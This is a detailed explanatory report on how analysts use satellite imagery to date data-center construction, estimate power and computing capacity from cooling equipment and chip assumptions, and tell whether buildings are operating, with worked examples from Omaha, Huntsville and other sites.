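The Bureau didn't measure the errors from the images and the software. Its published confidence intervals include only the sampling error of the survey part, since the satellites covered all of each selected area. The Bureau also couldn't match houses in the images to their permits in time for publication, because the addresses of new houses often weren't in any mapping database yet. Matching them a year later might be possible and would be a much better test of the dates.

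The survey also has errors. Builders report some starts late, and the Bureau scales up its first estimates to allow for reports that arrive up to 12 months afterwards. If the survey and the automated dating disagree in a given month, the error could therefore be in either one.

Czaplicki and colleagues say the U.S. Census Bureau has discontinued the product in its current form, while the Bureau's *Monthly Single-Family Housing Starts Using Satellite Imagery* describes it as "on pause" and gives no firm date for its return. Extending the product to a whole region or the country would have required a lot of expensive imagery, and competition for satellite time could have left some months without coverage. The researchers now propose combining lower-resolution images with permit counts. This will be harder for houses than for data centers, because a house of 200 square metres covers only two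 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image.

### The lag between permit and start

The Bureau's ordinary survey also shows why a permit date is a poor substitute for a start date. To estimate the starts in a month, the Bureau makes 14 calculations for permits of different ages. Twelve cover permits issued in that month and in each of the 11 months before it, one covers permits 12 to 17 months old, and one covers permits 18 to 59 months old.

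Each calculation scales the survey sample up to the known number of permits. Suppose the sample implies that local offices authorised 900 houses in March and that builders started 90 of them in June. If the full count for March is 1,000, the Bureau estimates that builders started 90 × 1,000/900 = 100 of those houses in June. It repeats this for permits of every age and adds the results.

A house started this month may have a permit that is almost five years old. The Bureau groups the oldest permits together, which suggests that such long waits are uncommon, though common enough to include.

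The error can also go the other way, because some houses start before the month of their permit. The calculation assumes that none do, but Czaplicki and colleagues list such houses among the causes of late reports. A permit date alone therefore doesn't establish the earliest or the latest possible start. The typical lag may be quite different for data centers, but their permit dates have the same weakness.

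Other public records were slow too. The Bureau tried using property maps to pick out residential land, but counties took from a couple of months to over a year to update them. The software wrongly excluded land where houses were already going up because it could still be zoned as farmland.

### IARPA's programme on large construction sites

IARPA's SMART programme (Space-Based Machine Automated Recognition Technique) is closer to the problem of dating a data center. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes its first task, which was to find large construction sites in satellite images and follow their progress. The sites cover more than 8,000 square metres and include factories, power plants, warehouses and electrical substations. The programme excludes detached houses, roads, solar farms and land that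 is cleared but not built on.

Human annotators labelled 1,174 such sites in detail, using images from Landsat 8, Sentinel-2 and the sharper commercial WorldView satellites. They assigned each image to one of four phases:

- No activity.
- Site preparation, which includes clearing and levelling the ground.
- Active construction, which begins with work on the foundations.
- Post construction, when all work appears to be complete.

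The programme had planned to use more phases, but annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart in the available images. They also needed an "unknown" label, which always applies to the time between the last image of one phase and the first image of the next, so even the reference dates are uncertain. The median site has 35 labelled images and the average project lasts about two years, or roughly one image every three weeks. If the images were evenly spaced, the error in a start date taken from the middle of a three-week gap would have a standard deviation of about six days. The actual spacing is irregular, which makes the uncertainty larger.

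The annotators took these reference dates mainly from historical images in Google Earth, because Goldberg and colleagues found that official construction databases were often incomplete, unreliable or inaccessible. SMART scores can therefore measure how closely software agrees with careful human analysts, but they don't reveal errors that both make, such as missing the first week of digging. In a check on 50 sites, two independent groups of annotators reached substantial agreement on the phases.

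### How GeoWATCH assigns a start date

The software company Kitware built one of the programme's main systems, GeoWATCH. Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, explain how it works in two steps:

1. The system searches a wide area at a resolution of 10 metres. It merges all the images that each satellite system took in a year into one, which removes most cloud, and marks places that seem to be under construction.
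2. It examines each of those places at 2 metres, using separate images instead of yearly ones, and assigns a phase to each image. The start date is the date of the first image labelled "site preparation". The end date is the date of the last one labelled "active construction".

The yearly images in the wide search are good for finding sites but can date a construction start only to within about a year. The closer examination can date it more precisely. It uses all available WorldView images, which Goldberg and colleagues say are usually taken one to six months apart, and only the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month.

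That monthly limit makes the start dates much less precise than Sentinel-2 allows. If the chosen image is equally likely to come from any day of a 30-day month, the gaps between images average 30 days but range from almost nothing to almost 60. Work is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one, so the gap that contains the start averages 35 days, and the first image to show work is 17.5 days late on average. If cloud hides a site on 60% of passes, using every clear Sentinel-2 image would reduce the average delay to 10 days. A WorldView image taken shortly after work began would also reduce the delay.

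GeoWATCH's dates are likely to be even later if the software misses faint early work. It labels an image "no activity" unless one of the construction phases scores above 0.3, and lightly disturbed ground may not score that high. Both problems are easy to reduce at a single site. Once the software has found the place and the approximate month, an analyst can look through the remaining Sentinel-2 images for the first sign of clearing.

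### What the published scores measure

SMART measures dating accuracy by average temporal error, the mean number of days between the software's date for a site entering a phase and the reference date, whether the software was early or late. If it dated three sites 10 days early, 5 days late and 30 days late, the average temporal error would be 15 days. This measure would be useful to someone dating data centers, but Goldberg and colleagues define it without giving results. They say only that identifying phases and predicting completion dates remained challenging.

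Most published scores are for finding sites. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024), an earlier description of the Kitware system, reports a test on free Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images. The system's average F1 score was 43%, and regional scores ranged from 0 to 71%. F1 combines the share of real sites that the software finds with the share of its detections that are real. A system that found 43% of sites and was right in 43% of its detections would score 43%. The test merged images over one-year periods, so it provides little evidence about dating accuracy.

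Crall and colleagues report that their F1 scores improved over 18 months of further training, and Kitware reports in *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* that the team exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the programme's second phase. Neither gives a date error in days. BlackSky, a satellite company that built another system for the programme, shows only example detections in *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025). A figure for date error is most likely to appear in a separate evaluation that SMART's test team published in 2025, which Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) cite in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*.

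Ramirez and colleagues also show why it is difficult to train software to date construction starts. About half of the phase labels in the released SMART data are for active construction, and only 13% are for site preparation, the phase that determines the start date. Many sites have only one or a few usable Sentinel-2 images, too few to show a change from one phase to another.

### From houses and warehouses to data centers

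The SMART results are more relevant to data centers than the housing results are. The Ajman data center is 100,000 square metres, about 12 times the programme's minimum size, so it should be easier to find than many of the test sites. The average project length of about two years is within the usual range for data centers. SMART's "site preparation" phase also begins with the same event that trackers use as the start of construction.

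Finding an unknown data center is harder than dating a known one. SMART's labels group factories, warehouses and power plants as "industrial", so software trained on them can learn to recognise large industrial sites but not to tell which ones are data centers. The Census Bureau's building-type network had trouble even with much broader categories. These limits don't matter when an analyst already has the address and only needs the date.

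The Bureau's corrections for missing data don't work for a single building. Multiplying a count by 30/33 makes sense for 110 houses, but a data center has only one start date, which the correction can't adjust. Filling a cloudy month with the previous month's starts works for an estate because builders put up the houses one after another, but it can't establish whether work is under way at a single data center site hidden by cloud.

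The corrections might be useful for counting monthly data center starts, although those counts would be small. They are hardly needed for yearly counts, because if starts are spread evenly through the year and every date is two weeks late, only about one project in 26 is counted in the wrong year.

Cost, which helped end the housing trial, is also much less of a problem for data centers. The Bureau needed new images of whole cities and counties every month. At the reseller price of $12 per square kilometre for new 50-centimetre images, one of the Bureau's image tiles, 9.2 kilometres on each side, would cost about $1,000. A data center fits easily inside the minimum order of 25 square kilometres, which costs $300.

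Neither programme tested the date when a building comes into use. The Bureau's software labelled a house complete when it had a finished roof, but the survey's definition requires finished flooring, which satellite images can't show. GeoWATCH's end date is the date of the last image that shows active construction. Because much of the work on a data center is done after the roof is finished, either rule could give an opening date that is months too early.

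## Sharp images of cooling equipment: estimating power and computing capacity

The electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and satellite images can show the equipment that removes it. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much power the data center can draw, since the images can't show electricity directly, and then estimates computing capacity from the power. The power estimate is usually correct to within a factor of 1.4, but the computing estimate can be wrong by much more.

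### Why cooling capacity tracks power

Nearly all the electricity the computers use becomes heat, so a hall whose computers draw 100 MW at full load needs a cooling system that can remove about 100 MW of heat.

Other equipment adds a little more heat. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb is that cooling uses 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to computing, and that electrical losses, lighting and offices use the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a data center with 100 MW of computers uses another 40 MW, of which electrical losses, lighting and offices would account for 8 to 16 MW. If all of that warms the inside of the building, the cooling system has to remove 108 to 116 MW of heat. Cooling capacity should therefore fall between IT power (100 MW here) and facility power (140 MW).

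Cooling capacity gives an upper limit on a data center's power, because the data center can't run for long at more power than it can cool. It can run at less. Owners usually buy some spare units and enough capacity for the hottest days, but they have little reason to install twice what they need because the equipment is expensive.

Weapons analysts used this reasoning long before AI data centers existed. *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012) measured the area of the cooling towers at Pakistan's Khushab reactors, which make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The areas suggested that each of the three finished reactors produces 40–90 MW of heat, a more than twofold range. This estimate put an upper limit on how much plutonium each reactor could make.

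Other researchers have used aerial images to measure air conditioning in cities. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes software that finds chillers and estimates their nominal capacity. *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), describes how researchers at KIT and a Swiss federal laboratory used software to count fans across Manhattan. They calculated 10.6 GW of installed cooling capacity and a cooling demand of 10 terawatt-hours a year.

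Dividing the Manhattan demand by the capacity gives about 940 hours of full use a year, or 11% of the time. Cooling capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much cooling a city uses, but it is a much better guide for a data center, because the computers produce heat day and night in every season.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's method has six steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, such as evaporative cooling towers or air-cooled chillers.
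2. Count the cooling units, and the fans on each unit.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans, or the floor space that a whole unit takes up.
4. Estimate the capacity of one unit with a regression, a formula fitted to data. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The one for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have their own.
5. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.
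6. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.

As formulas, the last two steps are:

- IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Suppose a site has 55 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. IT power is then 55 × 2 ÷ 1.1 = 100 MW. Facility power is 120 MW if the peak PUE is 1.2, and 140 MW if it is 1.4.

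With 30-centimetre pixels, a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide. A one-pixel error puts the estimated diameter off by about 5% and the estimated area off by about 11%. The fan's area limits how much air it can move. Chiller fans are usually less than a metre across, or about three pixels. An analyst can count fans that small but can't measure them well, which is probably why the chiller formula uses the number of fans.

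Counting cooling units also shows how far installation has progressed. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, three of the second building's towers were in place by late July 2024. Epoch AI counted no power for the building until November, when it judged the building operational.

The default peak PUE of 1.4 has a fairly weak basis. Epoch AI averaged two published figures: 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, for data centers above 30 MW, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for sites with several types of Nvidia chips. The Uptime Institute's figure is an average PUE, and Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher.

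Ren, Islam and Wierman point out in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) that the summer peak in demand for cooling often lasts for hours a day and can be especially large in systems that don't evaporate water.

The type of cooling therefore affects peak PUE as well as the estimate of capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. If cooling accounts for 24 to 32 MW of the 40 MW of other load in the example above, halving it would reduce the peak PUE from 1.4 to between 1.24 and 1.28, closing most of the gap to the hyperscaler default of 1.2. Choosing the wrong default changes the estimate of facility power by about 17% but does not affect the estimate of IT power.

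### Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with one of the Omaha buildings. The caption to its satellite image counts seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and gives the model's estimate of their total capacity as 210.5 MW. A state air-quality permit provides a check, because it lists how much water the towers circulate: 144,480 gallons per minute. Epoch AI converts this into heat using standard industry ratios:

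1. One "cooling tower ton" corresponds to 3 gallons per minute, so the flow is 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons.
2. One such ton is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) an hour, or 4,396 watts, so the capacity is 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The model's estimate is within 1% of this, but the permit's flow is for two buildings, not one. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), which accompanies the draft permit, lists 14 towers with two fan cells each, seven at building 1 and seven at building 2. Each cell circulates 5,160 gallons per minute.

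| | Towers | Fans | Gallons per minute | Cooling (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, both buildings | 14 | 28 | 144,480 | 211.7 |
| Permit, one building | 7 | 14 | 72,240 | 105.9 |
| Epoch AI's caption, one building | 7 | 14 | 144,480 | 210.5 |

The caption probably contains a mistake. Taken literally, it means that the model overestimated the building's cooling by a factor of two. But in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, each building has 79 MW of IT power. Cooling of 210.5 MW for one building would be 2.7 times its IT power, which makes no sense. If the 210.5 MW is for all 14 towers, the model's estimate is 15.0 MW per tower, which agrees with the permit's 15.1 MW.

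This agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the permit gives only the flow of water, and the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. A gallon weighs 8.34 pounds, so 3 gallons per minute is about 1,500 pounds an hour. Cooling a pound of water by 1°F removes one BTU, so removing 15,000 BTU an hour from that flow implies a drop of 10°F (5.6°C). If Google designed for a drop of 15°F, the same flow would remove half as much heat again, or about 318 MW. The permit supports the model's estimate of nominal capacity, but it can't show how much heat Google expects the towers to remove.

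The conversion from cooling to IT power implies a cooling overhead of 1.33 for the two buildings (210.5 MW of cooling divided by 158 MW of IT power). Electrical losses and lighting would justify an overhead of only 1.04 to 1.08, given Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google.

At least two explanations are possible. A cooling tower ton is 25% larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration, because a tower serving a chiller must also remove the heat from the chiller's compressor. Removing that 25% leaves an overhead of 1.07. Alternatively, one tower in seven may be a spare, which would leave an overhead of 1.14. An analyst who ignored both possibilities and divided by 1.07 would get about 98 MW of IT power per building instead of 79 MW.

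Cleanview, a commercial tracker, gives 87 MW for the site's third building. Epoch AI estimates 79 MW of IT power for the same building, or about 95 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Cleanview's figure differs from Epoch AI's by only about 10%, whether it refers to IT power or facility power. This agreement is modest evidence that the estimates are right, since the trackers may have used some of the same records.

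The site may also grow beyond Epoch AI's forecast. In July 2026, Nebraska proposed to allow 24 more towers with two cells each, according to *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a notice from the state's Department of Water, Energy, and Environment named after the permit holder. At seven towers per building, that is enough for three or four buildings, while Epoch AI expects two more. The gap would be smaller if some of the 24 are for the third building, whose towers are already standing.

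### How large the error is

Two cooling units that look identical from above can have different capacities, because an image doesn't show how fast the fans can turn or what temperatures the engineers chose. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, or 50 to 200 MW for an estimate of 100 MW.

Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It knows the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. For other sites, the model's estimates are between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimated 100 MW for a site, there would be an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

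Two cases are very few, and they test only part of the method. Knowing a site's cooling capacity can confirm the regression, but not the cooling overhead used to convert that capacity into IT power. At Omaha, which is probably one of the two, the overhead is more doubtful than the regression. The other reference values test the final IT power figure, but some are also estimates.

The range of 77% to 118% also overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data after initially finding larger errors. Epoch AI had earlier described the differences as a factor of 1.5 or less, whereas 77% corresponds to a factor of 1.3. Some of that improvement may be real, since the tuning also drew on theory. A fairer test would tune the model on some of the sites and measure its errors on the others.

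The factor of 1.4 is therefore the better guide for a new site. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value would be off by more than a factor of 1.3 in about a third of cases, more than 1.7 in about one in 20, and more than 2 in fewer than one in 100.

Errors don't average out across a campus of identical buildings. If the owner bought the same chiller for all eight buildings and the regression overestimates that chiller by 20%, the total for the campus is also 20% too high. Errors should average out more across sites with different equipment.

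### Cooling the model can't read

None of these error ranges accounts for misidentifying the type of cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the cooling units were air-cooled condensers.

Cooling towers and air-cooled condensers can both look like rows of large fans from above. A cooling tower evaporates water, which takes up a lot of heat, while an air-cooled condenser only warms the air that passes through it. The same fan area therefore removes much less heat in a condenser, and a formula fitted to cooling towers greatly overestimates a condenser's cooling capacity. A sharper image might not have helped, but evidence of whether the equipment used water would have been more useful.

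Epoch AI noticed this error because the answer was absurd. If the wrong formula had made a site look 60% too large, the result might have seemed plausible and gone into the database. An analyst who isn't sure of the cooling type should calculate the power for each possibility and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

The standard Amazon building has no obvious fans to count. Its cooling system is hard to analyse from directly above, and Epoch AI leaves it out of the model. If the buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle campus follow the standard design, the estimate of 1,037 MW there must come from other evidence. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, which would reduce the problem over time.

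### Estimating power from floor area

When the cooling equipment is hidden or not yet installed, an analyst can instead estimate power by multiplying the building's floor area by a typical power density in watts per square metre. Free images are sharp enough for this, and the analyst can do it as soon as the building's outline is visible.

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate version in *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They had the power capacity of 1,795 US data centers, mostly from the commercial database Baxtel. To estimate the capacity of another 337, they trained a machine-learning model on floor area, climate, the regional grid operator and whether the site was a hyperscale data center. Floor area accounted for 76% of the total importance of the inputs, and hyperscale status for 11%.

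The model's R² was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every site. Because R² is based on squared errors, 0.77 means the model's typical error was about half what guessing the average would give.

The sites ranged from 0.04 MW to 325 MW, with a median of 4.5 MW. A model can score well on such a wide range just by distinguishing small buildings from huge ones, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. The model also tended to underestimate capacity.

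In a successor study, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, looked at 403 hyperscale sites with an average capacity of 39.9 MW. They trained a similar model on the 397 sites with known capacity and tested it in several ways:

| Sites held back for the test | R² | Average error (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| One random 15% | 0.81 | 8.1 |
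| Random 15%, repeated | 0.49 | 10.4 |
| Whole grid regions | 0.67 | 12.3 |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 11.8 |
| Whole climate categories | 0.28 | 13.5 |

The single random test gave the best score, and repeating it with different random samples lowered the R² to 0.49. The 2024 study's score of 0.77 may also be partly due to a lucky sample, although it should be more stable because that study had over four times as many sites.

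The researchers recommend using the climate test to judge how well the model would do in a new region. The model's R² on this test was 0.28, so its typical error was only about 15% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The average error of 13.5 MW is a third of the average site's capacity.

These weak scores hardly affect the 2026 study's national totals, because the researchers needed the model for only six of the 403 sites. Leaving those six out changed total electricity use by about 1%. The scores matter much more to someone estimating the capacity of one building.

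The simple density rule has a similar problem. The median density in the 2026 study is 1,560 watts per square metre, and the middle half of sites range from 1,110 to 2,140, so about half of the sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the median. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within the same factor of the true value, so cooling equipment appears to be considerably better evidence than floor area. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI estimated its own accuracy and the 2026 study depends on the capacities in Baxtel's database.

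AI buildings can also be much denser than the average. Cleanview lists the third Omaha building at 312,985 square feet, or about 29,000 square metres. After excluding outliers, the 2024 study found an average density of 988 watts per square metre and the 2026 study 1,625, partly because the later study covered only hyperscale sites. The Omaha building's facility power would be:

| Method | Facility power (MW) |
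|---|---|
| Floor area, 2024 density | 29 |
| Floor area, 2026 density | 47 |
| Epoch AI (79 MW of IT power × 1.2) | 95 |

Even the newer density gives only half of Epoch AI's estimate. Neither study separates AI data centers from others, and a density based on buildings from before the AI boom will underestimate many new ones. Extra storeys also lead to underestimates, because an image from above shows only the footprint.

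Floor area is still a useful check. At the Omaha building's density of roughly 3,000 watts per square metre, a 1.5 GW building would need 500,000 square metres of floor, or a square about 700 metres on each side if it had one level. The same calculation for Fairwater would have given reason to doubt the cooling estimate.

The power density and the floor area have to cover the same parts of the building. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) includes a method that uses only the floor area of the computer rooms, then multiplies by PUE to add cooling. The densities from Guidi and colleagues are for the whole building and already include cooling, so multiplying them by PUE would count the cooling twice.

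*AI climate trajectories* also ranks the possible methods in a fixed order: reported or validated power, methods based on server racks and floor space, the number of chips, and lastly an ambiguous power figure. Epoch AI, by contrast, considers a chip count more trustworthy than its own cooling model. They may disagree partly because a chip count can mean different things. A confirmed number of installed chips of a known type is very good evidence of IT power, but a number from a press release might describe a plan.

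### From megawatts to chips

To estimate computing capacity, Epoch AI works out how much of the IT power reaches the AI chips and then how many chips that power could run:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- Performance = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip
- H100-equivalents = performance ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

Server overhead covers other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. IT overhead covers equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. The last number is the H100's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, in operations per second.

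A data center with 100 MW of IT power might use Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, each the size of a rack and containing 72 B200 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 1,200 watts and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

1. Dividing 100 MW by the IT overhead of 1.14 leaves 87.7 MW for the servers.
2. Dividing that by the server overhead of 1.53 leaves 57.3 MW for the chips.
3. At 1,200 watts each, 57.3 MW can run about 47,800 chips.
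4. Together, they can perform 2.39 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
5. Dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 121,000 H100-equivalents.

If the 100 MW were facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 71.4 MW for IT equipment, and the estimate would be 86,000 H100-equivalents. About 41% of the facility power would reach the chips. As a check, applying the same steps to the 206 MW at Abilene gives 249,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 255,000.

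The calculation also works in reverse, from chip count to power. If a company says it has installed 50,000 of these chips, IT power is 50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14, or about 105 MW. Epoch AI uses figures like this to check its cooling model. Both overhead factors (1.53 and 1.14) come from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, so IT power at a real site with more storage or a different network will differ somewhat.

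### How a wrong chip compounds a wrong power estimate

Suppose the same 100 MW data center contains H100s. Each uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a server overhead of 1.82 for Nvidia's standard H100 server. The site would hold 100 MW ÷ (700 W × 1.82 × 1.14), or about 69,000 chips. An analyst who assumed GB200 servers would overestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of 1.75, even if the power estimate were exact.

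Huawei's Ascend chips would make the error larger. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 48,000 per 100 MW. Assuming GB200 chips would therefore give an estimate 2.5 times too high. SemiAnalysis found the same ratio when it compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with the GB200 NVL72, although it used 16-bit arithmetic.

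Errors in estimated power and chip type multiply. The table gives the true computing capacity of a site an analyst estimated at 100 MW and 121,000 H100-equivalents. The columns cover Epoch AI's 80% range for IT power.

| Chips actually installed | True IT power 71 MW | 100 MW | 140 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 servers | 86,000 | 121,000 | 169,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 49,000 | 69,000 | 96,000 |
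| Huawei Ascend (Horinger mix) | 34,000 | 48,000 | 67,000 |

If the site has H100s and its true power is 71 MW, the estimate of computing capacity is too high by a factor of about 2.5. If it has H100s and its true power is 140 MW, the errors partly cancel and the estimate is about 25% too high. Suppose the chip guess, like the power estimate, has an 80% range, in this case a factor of 1.75 either way. If the power and chip errors are independent, the combined 80% range is a factor of 1.9 either way.

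The chip type matters most when sites open in different years. Epoch AI gives every building at Omaha the same IT power, but its estimates of computing capacity differ by a factor of 10:

| Omaha building | Opening | IT power added (MW) | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 |
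| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 |

The opening date therefore also affects the computing estimate. The fifth building is due six months after the fourth and gets about a third more computing from the same power. If the fourth opened six months late with the newer chips, a forecaster would be wrong about both its date and its capacity. An owner can also replace the chips in a finished building without changing anything a satellite can see.

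When a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from estimates of which chips the company owned at the time. It assumes a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google data center opening in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of Google's own chips, TPU v6e and TPU v7. This method is reasonable for a company's average site, but less so for a single building, because companies don't spread their newest chips evenly.

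Using ownership estimates to work out what is inside a data center could also be circular, because Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that is independent of that analysis for this step.

Even a disclosed chip count can be misread by a factor of two. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module that contains two B200 chips, so a GB200 NVL72 server has 36 GB200s but 72 B200s. Epoch AI finds that industry sources that mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to list speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the figure. Epoch AI halves those speeds because, to its knowledge, most large training runs don't use sparsity.

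H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions against relying on operations per second alone. Some AI work depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory, or on how much memory it has. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic speed, but 1.9 times for the same memory bandwidth and only 1.2 times for the same amount of memory. A site with Huawei chips may therefore be more useful for some work than its H100-equivalents suggest.

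## Fan blur, steam and heat: telling whether a building is running

A data center can have all its cooling equipment in place and still be waiting for chips, grid power or permission to run its generators. Analysts look for signs that it is giving off heat, such as spinning fans, steam or warm equipment, to tell whether it is running. If they find none, they estimate the opening date from how long ago the building looked finished.

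A building can show clear signs of heat before it does any computing. Crews test the cooling before the building opens, often with electric heaters in place of servers, so the fans spin and the exhaust is warm even though no AI chips are running.

### Coloured blur on fans

Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. A moving object therefore appears in a different place in each colour band, as *Velocity Analysis of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) explains. When software combines the bands into one picture, stationary objects line up, but moving ones appear as coloured copies.

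*Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) estimates a delay of 0.39 seconds between neighbouring bands on one of Planet's satellites. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) gives about 0.8 seconds between the green and blue bands, enough for a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second to move four 3-metre pixels.

If a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across turns twice a second, its blade tips travel at about 35 metres per second (π × 5.5 × 2). In a hundredth of a second they move 35 centimetres, which is more than one pixel in a 30-centimetre image. Even a very short delay between bands therefore leaves coloured smears on a spinning fan, while a still fan keeps its normal colour.

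Misaligned bands can also produce false colour, but they would tint the edges of roofs and parked trucks too, so an analyst can check for this. Wind turning an idle fan is harder to rule out, though wind is unlikely to turn a whole row.

The blur doesn't show how fast a fan is turning, because the blades look alike. A four-bladed fan looks the same after a quarter turn as after a half turn. The Federation of American Scientists also says that analysts can't determine fan speed from imagery, so they can't use the blur to judge how hard the cooling system is working.

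The number of blurred fans affects how strong the evidence is. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes colour on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings with 133 MW of IT power were running.

The blur also shows only that a building was running by the date of the image. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses coloured fans as its evidence that Building 2, which raised the site's IT power from 27 to 82 MW, was operational on 20 May 2026. The previous entry, from 22 January 2025, describes the building as in early construction, so it could have opened many months before May 2026.

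The evidence from Huntsville, Alabama, is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, in its entry for 2 February 2026, reports colour, a sign of movement, on only a few of Building 1's fans, and construction equipment and unfinished ground around Building 2. Building 1 could have been under test or using only one hall. It could also have been running normally, since cooling needs less airflow in winter.

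Epoch AI counted no capacity at Huntsville on that date. It estimated that Building 1 opened 30 days later, with 78 MW, and that Building 2 opened after 120 days, bringing the total to 146 MW. That was a reasonable way to handle a doubtful sign, but the latest satellite image in the entry, from 31 January, was taken before both estimated openings. The site's "operational" status therefore depends on the two estimated delays.

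### Steam, snow and parked cars

An evaporative cooling tower releases warm, damp air. When this air meets colder air, some of the water vapour condenses into a visible cloud. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats steam as clear evidence that two buildings were running, which seems right, because an idle tower has no warm water to evaporate. A lack of steam is much weaker evidence that a building is idle, because the vapour may not condense on a warm, dry day and air-cooled equipment produces none.

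Snow can reveal idle equipment. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, includes a note dated 23 December 2025 on Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China. Some chillers on two buildings seemed to have snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off and the clear ones were probably running. Epoch AI left the buildings out of its total that day but added them 11 days later, because it expected the work to be finished.

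Video can show directly whether fans are turning. In April 2026 the operator of an Oracle data center in Batam, Indonesia, posted a video of fans turning at all three buildings. Drone video of the Lake Mariner site in New York, taken on 8 May, shows no fans moving at a building that Epoch AI had counted as running since 31 March. The site's owner, TeraWulf, had said in February that half the building was operational and that the other half would follow in March. According to Globaia's copy of the data, Epoch AI noted the conflict but kept the building's 42 MW in its total. Cool weather might explain why some fans weren't moving, but it's a poor explanation for why none were.

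Parked cars are the weakest sign that a building is running. The Federation of American Scientists says they show only that staff are probably on site, and construction crews park there too. At Eagle Mountain, the cars add little to the evidence from the fans.

### Vineland: installed but cold

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which warm surfaces emit more strongly than cold ones. The vendor SynMax used one on a drone to check the Nebius data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The first building, a 50 MW facility, had a reported start date of October 2025, but on 9 March 2026 SynMax found that the cooling units across its roof were all cold. The second building had a reported start date of February 2026 but was still a steel frame with some wall panels.

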